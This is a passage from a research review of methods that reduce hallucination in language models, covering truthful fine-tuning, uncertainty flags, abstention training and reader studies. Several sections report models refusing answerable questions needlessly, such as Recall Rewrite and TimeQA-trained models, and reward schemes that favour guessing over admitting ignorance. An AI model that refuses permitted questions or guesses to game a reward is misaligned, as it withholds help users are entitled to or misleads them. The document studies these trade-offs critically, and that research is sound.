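### True claims kept and false claims dropped

Counting supported and unsupported claims separately avoids this problem, because a refusal adds nothing to either total. The table shows how each method changed the totals for Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with ordinary tuning on the same prompts. The unsupported-claim totals are calculated from the published shares and rounded to the nearest hundred.

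| Method | Biography: supported | Biography: unsupported | WildHalu: supported | WildHalu: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIT-cut | −18 | −2,900 | +52 | −600 |
| Evidence Rewrite | −1,398 | −4,000 | −217 | −500 |
| Recall Rewrite | −2,500 | −7,000 | −1,902 | −1,300 |
| FLAME | +5 | +800 | −177 | +500 |

UNIT-cut provides the best evidence that helpfulness and truthfulness need not conflict. On Biography, it reduced the number of unsupported claims by about 2,900 over 500 prompts, while losing only 18 supported claims.

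Recall Rewrite reduced both supported and unsupported claims, and whether that was a good trade depends on the prompts. On Biography, it lost one supported claim for nearly every three unsupported claims it avoided. On WildHalu, it lost more supported claims than unsupported ones. About three-quarters of the ordinary model's claims on WildHalu were already right, so extra caution was more likely to remove something true.

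A single answer can become both more helpful and more truthful, or less of both. Asked about the Brandenburg Gate, the ordinary model made 7 true claims and 6 false ones, while the Recall Rewrite model made 11 true claims and no false ones. It left out the false claims about white marble and the Peace of Westphalia and corrected the year of completion to 1791. But when asked about Glaceon, a Pokémon, the Recall Rewrite model wrongly said it has wings and made 6 true claims and 15 false ones, while the ordinary model made 15 true claims and 4 false ones.

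The result for UNIT-cut comes from one small base model and an automatic fact-checker. A supported claim is not always useful. Becker and colleagues note that the checker accepts generic statements, such as that a singer "has released several albums", even when the singer is fictitious. UNIT-cut may have replaced some specific facts with safe generalities, and this would not show up in the totals.

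### Why the informativeness judge sees a loss

Even if UNIT-cut kept every useful fact, the informativeness judge that Wu and colleagues used would probably give it a lower score. In Becker and colleagues' test, the ordinary model's biographies averaged about 10 supported and 18 unsupported claims, while UNIT-cut's averaged about 10 and 12. Because the judge doesn't score correctness, it would compare 28 details with 22 and might well rate the longer biography higher, even though a reader would learn about as many true things from the shorter one and fewer false ones.

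The example is hypothetical, since Becker and colleagues didn't use this judge, but it helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. In Wu and colleagues' 32 comparisons, UNIT-cut raised truthfulness every time and lowered informativeness 21 times. Both effects were statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.002 for the loss of informativeness. Removing only invented details could produce the same pattern, so these results aren't conclusive evidence that helpfulness and truthfulness conflict.

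Some of the missing details were probably true, so the loss was probably not entirely harmless. Wu and colleagues report the share of claims that were true and the judge's verdicts, but not the number of true claims, so it's unclear how much of the loss mattered.

### Questions on which the goals agree

Wu and colleagues cite an earlier paper that found instruction tuning did not lower performance on benchmarks of factual knowledge. That paper, *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), is by Hao Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the developers of WildHalu.

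Both results could be right, because such benchmarks usually require a short answer or a choice between options, and a model that picks the right option can still make up many facts when it writes a biography. Becker and colleagues' models barely differed on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The ordinary model scored 54.4%, UNIT-cut 52.6% and Recall Rewrite 55.5%. UNIT-cut scored lowest, although its biographies were clearly more accurate than the ordinary model's. The older finding is therefore good evidence that tuning leaves much of a model's knowledge intact, but weak evidence about long answers.

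*Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, a 2026 conference paper on preference training, takes a position between the two views. According to the paper, existing methods treat truthfulness and helpfulness as either agreeing on every example or conflicting on every one. In its analysis, the two agree on most examples and conflict on a small subset.

Helpfulness and truthfulness favor the same answer in some pairs and different answers in others. If one answer about Paris gives the right population and the other gives a wrong one, the first is both more truthful and more helpful. But if one answer about an obscure athlete is a detailed, partly invented biography and the other is "I don't know", a judge of helpfulness may prefer the first and a judge of truthfulness the second. Weighting truthfulness heavily in every pair could teach the model to refuse too often.

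The paper's method, CAMP, estimates when helpfulness and truthfulness conflict and adjusts how strongly the model learns from each example. In experiments on UltraFeedback, a public set of rated answers, and on several hallucination tests, it improved truthfulness and balanced the two goals better than the methods it was compared with.

The size of the conflicting subset must depend on the questions, however. A general collection contains many requests that a model can answer correctly, so it is not surprising that helpfulness and truthfulness agree on most of them. Conflicts are probably much more common in biography, which includes many people about whom a small model has learned little. The training method also matters. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on Alpaca, self-distillation protected facts the model had already learned, with no apparent loss of helpfulness.

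### OLMo 3 after each stage of training

Most of these experiments stop after instruction tuning, so the conflict might disappear after the later stages of training. Becker and colleagues provide some evidence by testing the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after each stage. On Biography, both the share of supported claims and the number of refusals rose, so the totals are more informative. The numbers of unsupported claims are again calculated from the shares.

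| Latest stage | Biography: refusals | Supported | Unsupported | WildHalu: refusals | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 7 | 6,939 | 2,000 |
| Preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 25 | 7,566 | 2,300 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 29 | 7,235 | 2,000 |

On Biography, the two later stages together cut unsupported claims by more than half, or about 6,000, while the number of supported claims rose slightly. The model wrote far fewer biographies, but each contained about 18 supported claims instead of 9. Part of that increase per biography probably comes from declining to write about the people it knew least about, but the totals cover all 500 requests, including those it declined.

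The model rarely refused on WildHalu, so changes in the answers themselves are easier to see. Preference training added about 630 supported claims and 340 unsupported ones, so only about 65% of the net addition was supported, compared with 78% of the claims the model made before. One would expect this if the model had moved on to facts it knew less well. Reinforcement learning then removed about 330 claims of each kind. After both stages, the model made about 300 more supported claims than after instruction tuning, and almost the same number of unsupported ones.

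So preference training did trade some accuracy for detail on WildHalu, but the full process did not. When Becker and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 base model with Recall Rewrite and no later stages, 82.7% of its WildHalu claims were supported, a higher share than for any official version. But it made 6,730 supported claims, about 500 fewer than the final official model. They didn't test whether adding the later stages to Recall Rewrite would both keep the higher accuracy and increase the number of supported claims.

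### The leading models in December 2026

OLMo 3 is a small model, and companies rarely publish the intermediate stages of their best models. But outsiders can test how the finished models balance answering against abstaining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores nothing. The net score runs from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, only three models were more likely to give a right answer than a wrong one.

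On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The test defines this rate as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right. The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate is not the share of a model's answers that are false. Fable 5.2's scores imply that out of every 100 questions, it got 79 right and 12 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9. Its hallucination rate would then be 12 out of 21, or about 57%. So a model can know a great deal and still guess at most of what it doesn't know. A model that knows little can also have a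 low rate if it declines most questions, which is probably how LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, got the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

The formula can even raise a model's hallucination rate when the model answers more questions correctly. If Fable 5.2 turned one of its 9 abstentions into a right answer, its rate would rise to 12 out of 20, or 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines accuracy and this rate in the company's overall index, with accuracy counting for twice as much. At these figures, the extra right answer would still lower the model's total very slightly, and this kind of conflict comes entirely from the scoring.

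Scoring explains only part of the difference between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, though. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore scored at most 64, so it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly and at most about 4% wrongly. This means Fable 5.2 gave at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions, and at least 7 more wrong ones. Someone might prefer Fable 5.2 if they can check the answers and Gemini 4 Carbon if they can't.

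A model that guesses more often trades truthfulness for helpfulness, but one that knows more, or is better at judging what it knows, can improve on both. Successive versions of Claude have changed in both ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%), but gave wrong answers more often when it didn't get a question right (72.6% compared with 63.6%). Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score stayed level. Claude Opus 5 also guessed more than its predecessor, according to The Decoder, but its net score rose by 7 points. Fable 5.2 then improved on both goals, with about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with 24 for Fable 5.1. This result came from the newer version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

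## Whether stated uncertainty points to the errors

Even Claude Fable 5.2's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience would matter less if readers knew which ones to doubt. UNIT-ref trains a model to end its answers with a list of doubtful claims. These lists match the model's own uncertainty fairly well, but they are a poor guide to which claims are false.

Wu and colleagues compared the flagged claims with the results of an automatic fact-check. They again used balanced accuracy, this time based on the shares of false claims flagged and true claims left unflagged. Over 18 combinations of model and training data, it averaged 53.1% on Biography and 52.0% on WildHalu, and random flags would score 50%. The best single result was 55.4% and the worst was 48.7%. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps true and false claims, which is probably a slip, since the main text has them the right way round.)

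### What the flags are worth to a reader

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 40 of them false, and its flags score 55%, close to the best result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 14 | 26 |
| True claims | 15 | 45 |

The model flagged 35% of the false claims and left 75% of the true ones unflagged, an average of 55%. A reader who checks all 29 flagged claims will find 14 errors, compared with about 12 from checking 29 claims at random. Of the 71 unflagged claims, 37% are false, only slightly less than the 40% for the whole text.

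Flags like these save very little work, and they could do harm if readers take the absence of a flag as reassurance. UNIT-ref encourages readers to do so, because it trains a model with nothing to flag to write that it is "confident about the accuracy and the truthfulness of the information provided".

### How much of the problem lies in the measure

Wu and colleagues reply that uncertainty does not perfectly predict whether a claim is false, and that claim-conditioned probability (CCP) only approximates uncertainty. To find the highest balanced accuracy CCP allows, they calculated CCP for every claim in the test answers and chose the threshold that best separated true claims from false ones. The result was only 57% to 66%. They conclude that UNIT-ref does reasonably well given this limit.

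The ceiling is low, averaging 63.3% on Biography and 60.9% on WildHalu, but the flags' gain over chance was still less than a quarter of what was possible.

A flag catches an error only if two links hold. The model has to recognise which of its claims CCP rates as uncertain, and those claims have to be false more often than the rest. For Llama 8B trained on all of LFRQA, the first link had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% on Biography, which is 0.190 above chance. The best CCP threshold gave 64.5% for the second, or 0.145 above chance. If the two links fail independently, the flags should beat chance by

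2 × 0.190 × 0.145 = 0.055

That gives a balanced accuracy of 55.5%, close to the actual 54.2%. On this rough estimate, a model that reported CCP perfectly would score 64.5%. If the measure were perfect but the model reported it only as well as it now reports CCP, the score would be 69%. Flaws in CCP as a measure therefore explain only about half of the shortfall in accuracy.

The ceiling is also uncertain. It is slightly too high because Wu and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing which claims were false. But mistakes by the automatic fact-checker would lower it towards 50%, which may be one reason CCP did better on hand-checked claims in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. Most importantly, the ceiling applies only to CCP, and another measure of the same model's uncertainty could have a higher one.

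### Confident errors and lucky guesses

No measure of uncertainty can detect an error that the model makes with full confidence. For example, Qwen3-4B-Base attributed the Beatles lyrics to U2 all ten times.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it is able to answer the question correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions that the model had shown it could answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) similarly found that about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations were above the certainty threshold in one setting. High-certainty errors also appeared in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

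The opposite mismatch is a correct answer that the model was uncertain about. *HACK* found many of these too, and they limit how well even a perfect measure of uncertainty could detect errors. Suppose a model makes 50 claims that each have a 90% chance of being true and 50 that each have a 50% chance, and it assigns them exactly those probabilities. If it flags the second group, it will catch 25 of the 30 false claims on average, but it will also flag 25 of the 70 true ones. Its balanced accuracy is 74%, although its calibration is perfect.

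### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model can also be uncertain because it has trouble recalling a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

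The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could write out their thinking first. The definitions account for some of this gap, since a fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage test, but as recalled only if the model gave a majority of right answers on all four questions.

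Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Smaller models had stored fewer facts. Gemma 3 lacked 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Missing knowledge is therefore still a large part of the problem for models of the size used in most fine-tuning experiments.

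Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the uncertainty a model states may depend on how someone asks, although they didn't measure stated uncertainty. A model might flag a claim that it could confirm by thinking for longer. In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

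A model's internal activations can also contain information that its answers don't show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They scored each answer in several ways, including by its token probabilities, by asking the model whether it was true, and with a probe. The probe was a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was right.

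One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. When asked to judge the answers, the model rated "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" equally likely to be true. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones. A warning based on token probabilities would have missed this error, while one based on the probe might have caught it.

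Across all the questions, the probe's score for ranking right answers above wrong ones was on average 40% higher than the best alternative's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that a model's internal state can reveal more than CCP can, but it doesn't show how much better the flags would be. Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same short question, while a flagging system has to compare unrelated claims in a long answer. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, unlike the measures it beat.

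### Penalising confident mistakes during training

One way to get a better signal is to change the training loss so that the model's token probabilities become a more reliable guide. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, developed such a loss and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. At each position in a training answer, it checks whether the model's most probable token matches the actual one. The loss is then

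- −(1 − p) × log(1 − tanh H) if the token matches
- −p × log(tanh H) if it doesn't

where p is the probability of the model's top choice, and H is the entropy of its predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. The function tanh squeezes H into the range from 0 to 1.

When the model's top choice is wrong, the loss is higher if the model was confident. If it was split evenly between two tokens, H is 0.69 and the loss is about 0.26. If it gave the wrong token a probability of 95% and another token 5%, H is 0.20 and the loss is about 1.55, six times as much. When the top choice is correct, the loss is higher if the model was unsure. One weakness is that a synonym counts as a mistake, so the model also learns to be unsure about wording, a kind of uncertainty that CCP was designed to ignore.

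The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new loss on CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage, and on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Detection is the chance that a wrong answer has a higher semantic entropy than a right one.

| Model | Questions | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | CoQA | 3.4 → 0.9 points | 68.9% → 77.4% |
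| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 24.1 → 20.9 points | 83.7% → 84.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | CoQA | 3.2 → 0.8 points | 69.1% → 76.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | TriviaQA | 22.4 → 13.7 points | 84.1% → 84.5% |

Accuracy held steady or rose as calibration improved. Ordinary fine-tuning on CoQA had lowered detection for the 7-billion-parameter model from 74.7% to 68.9%, and the new loss raised it above its original level. On TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, detection barely improved and the calibration error remained large.

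Results on biographies depended heavily on how Krishnan and colleagues measured uncertainty. For a model trained on CoQA, detection rose from 51% to 74% with predictive entropy, which is based on the probabilities of several sampled answers, but only from 53% to 54% with semantic entropy. The researchers also judged the biographies by comparing them with GPT-4's, which can also contain errors. Because these scores apply to whole answers, they don't show whether the loss would help readers find the false claims in a biography.

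### Removing borderline training examples

Methods such as R-Tuning count a lucky guess as knowledge and may count a badly formatted right answer as ignorance. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's activations to remove these doubtful examples. Their method, GeoDe, has four steps:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions.
2. A probe learns to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly.
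3. The probe scores a second set of questions, and only the quarter on which it is most decisive stay in the training data.
4. Questions that the probe expects the model to fail get the answer "I don't know", while the others keep their correct answers.

The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and GeoDe keeps the questions farthest from it. The probe did little better than chance on the 10% of questions nearest the boundary.

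The next table shows how the choice of training questions affected Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA. The answering score is higher when the model still answers the questions it originally got right, and the abstention score is higher when it declines those it got wrong. Both scores also account for false positives, and the combined score is their harmonic mean.

| Training questions | Answering | Abstention | Combined |
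|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection (R-Tuning) | 75.8 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| All right or all wrong in ten attempts | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| Nearest quarter | 75.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Middle quarter | 74.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 |

The steady rise from the nearest quarter to the farthest supports the idea that borderline examples do harm. But the total gain over R-Tuning is only 2.6 points, and asking each question ten times achieves nearly half of that without a probe. On three other question sets, GeoDe beat R-Tuning by about 5 points with Llama 3 8B and by 0.5 to 3 points with Qwen.

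Cleaner examples don't remove the trade-off. When An and colleagues raised the share of known questions in the training data, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters and didn't test long answers. GeoDe also gives the model no examples of how to handle borderline questions, which users will keep asking.

### Whether readers make good use of warnings

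Even accurate warnings help only if readers act on them sensibly, and Wu and colleagues didn't test their reflections with readers. Evidence on other kinds of warning is mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier work in which highlighting uncertain words made people less likely to over-rely on AI when searching for information. *HoT* (2025) cites a study in which poor highlights made people less accurate on classification tasks.

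In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlights on uncertain words. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

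The displays did change how people behaved. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% in the group without warnings. Those who saw a score for each step opened a source link on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the AI's scores were often overconfident, so the signal may have been as much to blame as the readers. But UNIT-ref's signal is also weak, and detailed warnings may make an answer look already checked.

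Checking also takes time. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 people to review long AI-written answers and let them check only five items in each. When every sentence had a plain label of low, medium or high support, each check took about 3.5 minutes, including writing down a verdict. At that rate, a UNIT-ref list of ten doubtful claims would take about 35 minutes to check.

The participants also used U-Lens, which picks out specific doubtful details, ranks them and explains what might be wrong with each. With it, they spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75 with the plain labels. The task took 22 minutes instead of 29, and they found it less demanding. Their verdicts were right 72.5% of the time, up from 62.5%, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant.

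However, about 92% of the items that people inspected with U-Lens contained real errors, compared with 48% of the claims that UNIT-ref flagged in the example of 100 claims. A ranked list of mostly needless warnings would probably save less time. Six of the 18 participants also worried that following the list interrupted their reading or distracted them from the rest of the text, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Flags as weak as UNIT-ref's would leave most of the errors in those parts.

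## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

A general assistant has to handle many topics, notice when a question has no answer, and write code and stories as well as biographies. Most results so far come from tests that resemble the training data, or from prompts that ask for facts about one named thing. There is fairly good evidence that the gains carry over to facts on new topics, and mixed evidence that they carry over to questions with no answer. For coding and maths, the main finding is that editing the training answers does little harm.

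### New factual topics

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning trains a model to add a special "I don't know" token after answers it is likely to get wrong. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares it with R-Tuning, an earlier method of the same type, on two sets of questions that neither method used for training. Both sets include ordinary questions. RefuNQ adds versions of these in which a made-up term replaces a noun, and SelfAware adds questions that have no definite answer. Both methods started from Llama 3.2 3B. The figures for right and wrong answers cover only the answerable questions, and those for wrong answers were calculated from the paper's other scores.

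| Test questions | Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | All answerable questions flagged | Unanswerable questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefuNQ | R-Tuning | 73% | 92% | 88% | 95% |
| RefuNQ | Knowledge-weighted | 20% | 55% | 47% | 67% |
| SelfAware | R-Tuning | 71% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| SelfAware | Knowledge-weighted | 17% | 53% | 42% | 16% |

On answerable questions, the flags carried over well. The knowledge-weighted model flagged a little over half of its wrong answers and less than about a fifth of its right ones, much as it did on the general and medical questions in the main tests. R-Tuning still flagged most of its answers, right or wrong.

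The flags did not reliably identify unanswerable questions. On SelfAware, the knowledge-weighted model flagged 42% of the answerable questions but only 16% of the unanswerable ones. R-Tuning also flagged a larger share of the answerable questions, though the gap was smaller. This is probably because both models learned to flag obscure facts. They would then flag a question about a made-up term, which resembles an obscure fact, but not a question about the meaning of life.

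The knowledge-weighted model also worked fairly well with a new format. When the prompt included a relevant passage, which its training examples never did, it flagged 3.5% of its right answers on HaluEval, down from 11.4% without the passage. But only 69% of its flags were on wrong answers, down from 92%, perhaps because the passage left fewer wrong answers to flag. The gains from RLEC, the method for following confidence targets, carried over less well. Training on maths and supplied passages hardly improved the reliability of the model's answers about obscure facts.

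### Made-up terms and false premises

Becker and colleagues tested their models on UnknownBench, which consists of RefuNQ and two other sets, FalseQA and NEC. They balanced each set so that half of its questions had no answer. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA rest on false premises, and those in NEC ask about made-up concepts. The table shows how often three of the models refused. The figures for answerable questions are calculated from the published scores.

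| Training answers | FalseQA: unanswerable | FalseQA: answerable | NEC: unanswerable | NEC: answerable | RefuNQ: unanswerable | RefuNQ: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 57% | 12% | 44% | 12% | 51% | 24% |
| UNIT-cut | 59% | 17% | 38% | 14% | 62% | 32% |
| Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% | 66% | 27% | 79% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite refused more of the questions it should have refused than the ordinary model did, but it also refused about twice as many of those it should have answered. Its accuracy, the share of questions on which it rightly chose to answer or refuse, was 1.8 points lower than the ordinary model's on FalseQA, but 3.8 points higher on NEC and 2.6 points higher on RefuNQ. So the model mostly became more likely to refuse, and only slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

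Becker and colleagues put more weight on the F1 score, on which Recall Rewrite came first in all three sets, with 69% to 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of refusals that were correct and the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. It favors cautious models, since one that refused every question would score 67%, well above the ordinary model's 56% on NEC and 58% on RefuNQ.

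UNIT-cut did not help consistently. On NEC, the model trained with it refused fewer of the unanswerable questions than the ordinary model. UNIT-cut mostly shortens training answers, so it gives the model few examples of refusing. Learning to invent fewer details about real people also doesn't necessarily teach a model to detect that a concept doesn't exist.

### Training on time-dependent questions

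Some questions have an answer for one date but not for another. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the example of who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, though the question has no answer. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, which pairs questions like this with long documents, and then tested whether the models would abstain on questions unrelated to dates.

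The test sets were SQuAD, which has questions about supplied passages, and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and HellaSwag. The table shows how many abstentions were correct and how many were needless, before and after training on the easier half of TimeQA.

| Model | Training | SQuAD: correct (of 1,531) | SQuAD: needless | MMLU: correct (of 240) | MMLU: needless | HellaSwag: correct (of 240) | HellaSwag: needless |
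|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 193 | 19 | 17 | 60 | 7 | 44 |
| 7B | Supervised | 1,062 | 330 | 42 | 92 | 33 | 134 |
| 1.5B | None | 1,266 | 1,047 | 18 | 103 | 36 | 267 |
| 1.5B | Supervised | 1,052 | 665 | 28 | 133 | 43 | 161 |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The gains from supervised training partly carried over to other tasks. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model identified 69% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions, up from 13%, but it also abstained needlessly far more often. On MMLU and HellaSwag, it still answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions. The smaller model identified fewer unanswerable SQuAD questions after training than before, although Zhou and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across both models. Training on the harder half of TimeQA helped less, and the smaller model identified fewer unanswerable questions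 on MMLU and HellaSwag than it had without training.

After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable SQuAD questions, compared with 1,266 before any training. A developer who looked only at accuracy on TimeQA itself would have missed this problem, because the same model gave more exactly correct responses there than GPT-4o, 43% to 40% on the easy questions and 36% to 30% on the hard ones.

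The rewards probably explain much of this. A correct abstention earned 1 point and a fully correct answer earned 2. A wrong answer lost no points, and it could earn partial credit if some of its words matched the correct answer. Only 12.4% of the easy training questions had no answer, so guessing usually earned more than abstaining, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Raising that share to 50% did not fix the problem, because the model then abstained on everything.

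The result is a serious warning, but a narrow one. It comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and a reward that barely discouraged guessing.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

A larger test suggests that large models have the problem too. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer. Some have unknown answers or false premises, while others leave out necessary details, ask for subjective judgements or depend on outdated information. They tested 20 leading models on these questions and found that larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

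Kirichenko and colleagues found that further training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining, reducing abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the subjects that such training covers. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often, but they don't think it makes models able to reason about uncertainty. These results date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

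*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* is more hopeful. It finds that reasoning models can recognise the flaws in unanswerable questions but still fail to abstain. Monitoring the model as it reasons and intervening before it answers raised the abstention rate without harming its reasoning. If models can already recognise these flaws, training may only need to teach them to act on what they recognise.

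### UCPO: a reward that adjusts to the question

Two papers from 2026 train models to abstain with reinforcement learning and test them on questions of this kind. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in giving abstention a fixed reward, as TruthRL does. Because GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, a fixed reward discourages abstaining on easy questions, even if the model still makes mistakes. On hard questions it encourages abstaining, so the model may learn to abstain on everything.

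UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. It then gives each abstention γ times the push that a right answer receives, where

γ = [wrong ÷ (abstained + wrong)] × (1 − abstained) − [right ÷ (right + wrong)] × abstained

and each word stands for that type's share of the group. An abstention becomes more probable when γ is positive and less probable when it is negative. The table compares this with a fixed scheme in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. It leaves out some smoothing that UCPO applies to small groups.

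| Eight answers to one question | Fixed reward for abstaining, minus the group average | UCPO's γ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstained | −0.19 | +0.49 |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 5 abstained | +0.06 | −0.10 |

UCPO encourages abstention while it is rare and the model still makes mistakes, and discourages it once it becomes common. The other scheme has the opposite effect in both cases.

Zeng and colleagues ran their main experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on unanswerable questions using five multiple-choice parts of AbstentionBench. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, produced no correct abstentions on any of the five. Accuracy in the table counts both right answers and correct abstentions.

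| Questions | Why some have no answer | Unanswerable caught, fixed reward | Unanswerable caught, UCPO | UCPO abstentions that were correct | Accuracy, ordinary training → UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Math | Missing context | 83% | 86% | 83% | 35% → 76% |
| GPQA | Missing context | 70% | 83% | 59% | 23% → 48% |
| Disambiguate | Unclear reference | 23% | 57% | 34% | 58% → 50% |
| MediQ | Missing patient details | 19% | 44% | 65% | 37% → 54% |
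| MoralChoice | No single right choice | 4% | 33% | 97% | 50% → 66% |

With UCPO, the model caught more unanswerable questions than with the fixed reward in every question set, averaging 61% compared with 40%. It did best on MMLU-Math, whose questions come from the same family of exams as the training data. It missed more than half of the unanswerable medical questions and two-thirds of the moral ones. On Disambiguate, where it may be unclear whom "she" refers to, two out of three of its abstentions were needless, and its accuracy was lower than with ordinary training.

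Zeng and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model. Of the answers it gave, 87% were right, compared with 77% for the same model when it was only prompted to admit uncertainty. But they tested it only on ordinary GPQA and MMLU questions, so this doesn't show whether a larger model would be better at recognizing unanswerable ones.

### Abstain-R1: saying what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) want a model that can't answer a question to explain why. One of their examples gives an equation for x and then asks for x² + y without defining y. A useful reply would point this out.

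They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 worked examples based on AbstentionBench, then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On the unanswerable problems, the model earned a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a second model judged that it had correctly identified what was missing. On answerable problems, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

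Under that last rule, the model does better by guessing than by abstaining when a problem is answerable but too hard for it. Abstain-R1 therefore learns to spot defective questions, which is a different skill from knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

The table shows results before and after training. Abstain-Test draws on the same sources as the training data, while the other two sets were new to the model.

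| Test | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% | 48.8% → 57.2% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% | 52.9% → 53.3% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% → 91.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

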